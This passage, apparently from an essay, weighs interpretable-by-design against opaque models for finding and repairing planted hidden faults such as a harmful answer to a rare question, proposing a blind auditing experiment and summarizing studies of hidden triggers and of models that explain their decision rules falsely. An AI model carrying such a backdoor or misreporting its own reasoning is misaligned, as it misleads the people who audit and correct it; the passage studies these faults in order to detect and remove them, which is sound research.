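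How much reading a model improves safety depends on what tests would have found anyway. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults and testing finds 50 of them. If reading the model removes 41% of the rest, about 30 remain. If readers notice only the faults that testers also notice, all 50 remain, and the developer's spending on readability has not made the model safer.

A repair made after reading the model needs the same checks as any other patch. Later training can change what a concept responds to, and people would then have to read the model again.

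### Planting faults to compare the two approaches

A direct test would be to train the same hidden fault, such as a harmful answer to one rare kind of question, into both models in matched pairs of interpretable and opaque models. Researchers should let training determine where each model stores the fault, because putting it directly into a named concept would give the interpretable model an unfair advantage.

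Separate teams would search the models for planted faults without knowing what the faults were. Each team would have the same hours, computing power and freedom to run ordinary tests. One group would read the interpretable models, and another would use post-hoc tools on the opaque ones. A third group would only test the opaque models, to show whether looking inside helped. Some models would contain no planted fault, so that the researchers could count false alarms.

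The teams would then repair the faults they found. The researchers would check whether each repair stopped the original failure and its variants, and compare the repaired model with a copy that never had the fault. If teams found 50% of the faults in opaque models and 70% in interpretable ones, the study would need about 90 faults in each kind of model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

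Researchers have already tried parts of this on opaque models. Orgad and colleagues describe a competition in which people using interpretability tools found 49% of the hidden triggers planted in image networks.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closer to the full comparison in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow hidden decision rules. Each rule used one to four of ten facts, for example to decide whether to buy a car. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

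Some of the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, and asking them worked at least as well as any tool for inspecting their internals. When models gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measured how strongly each fact affected the decision improved the investigator's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. These small gains are discouraging for post-hoc inspection because the rules were far simpler than those a developer would worry about in a frontier model. But Zhong and colleagues did not include models that were interpretable by design, and they measured how well the investigator predicted decisions, not whether it could repair a fault.

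Predictive accuracy alone can't show which approach is safer. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a readable additive model with an explained black box. The black box had an AUC of 0.917 and the additive model 0.900, and the explanations recovered most of what the black box had learned. These results favour the black box for prediction, but the pneumonia networks were accurate too. A safety comparison would have to measure how many dangerous patterns people find and remove with each approach.
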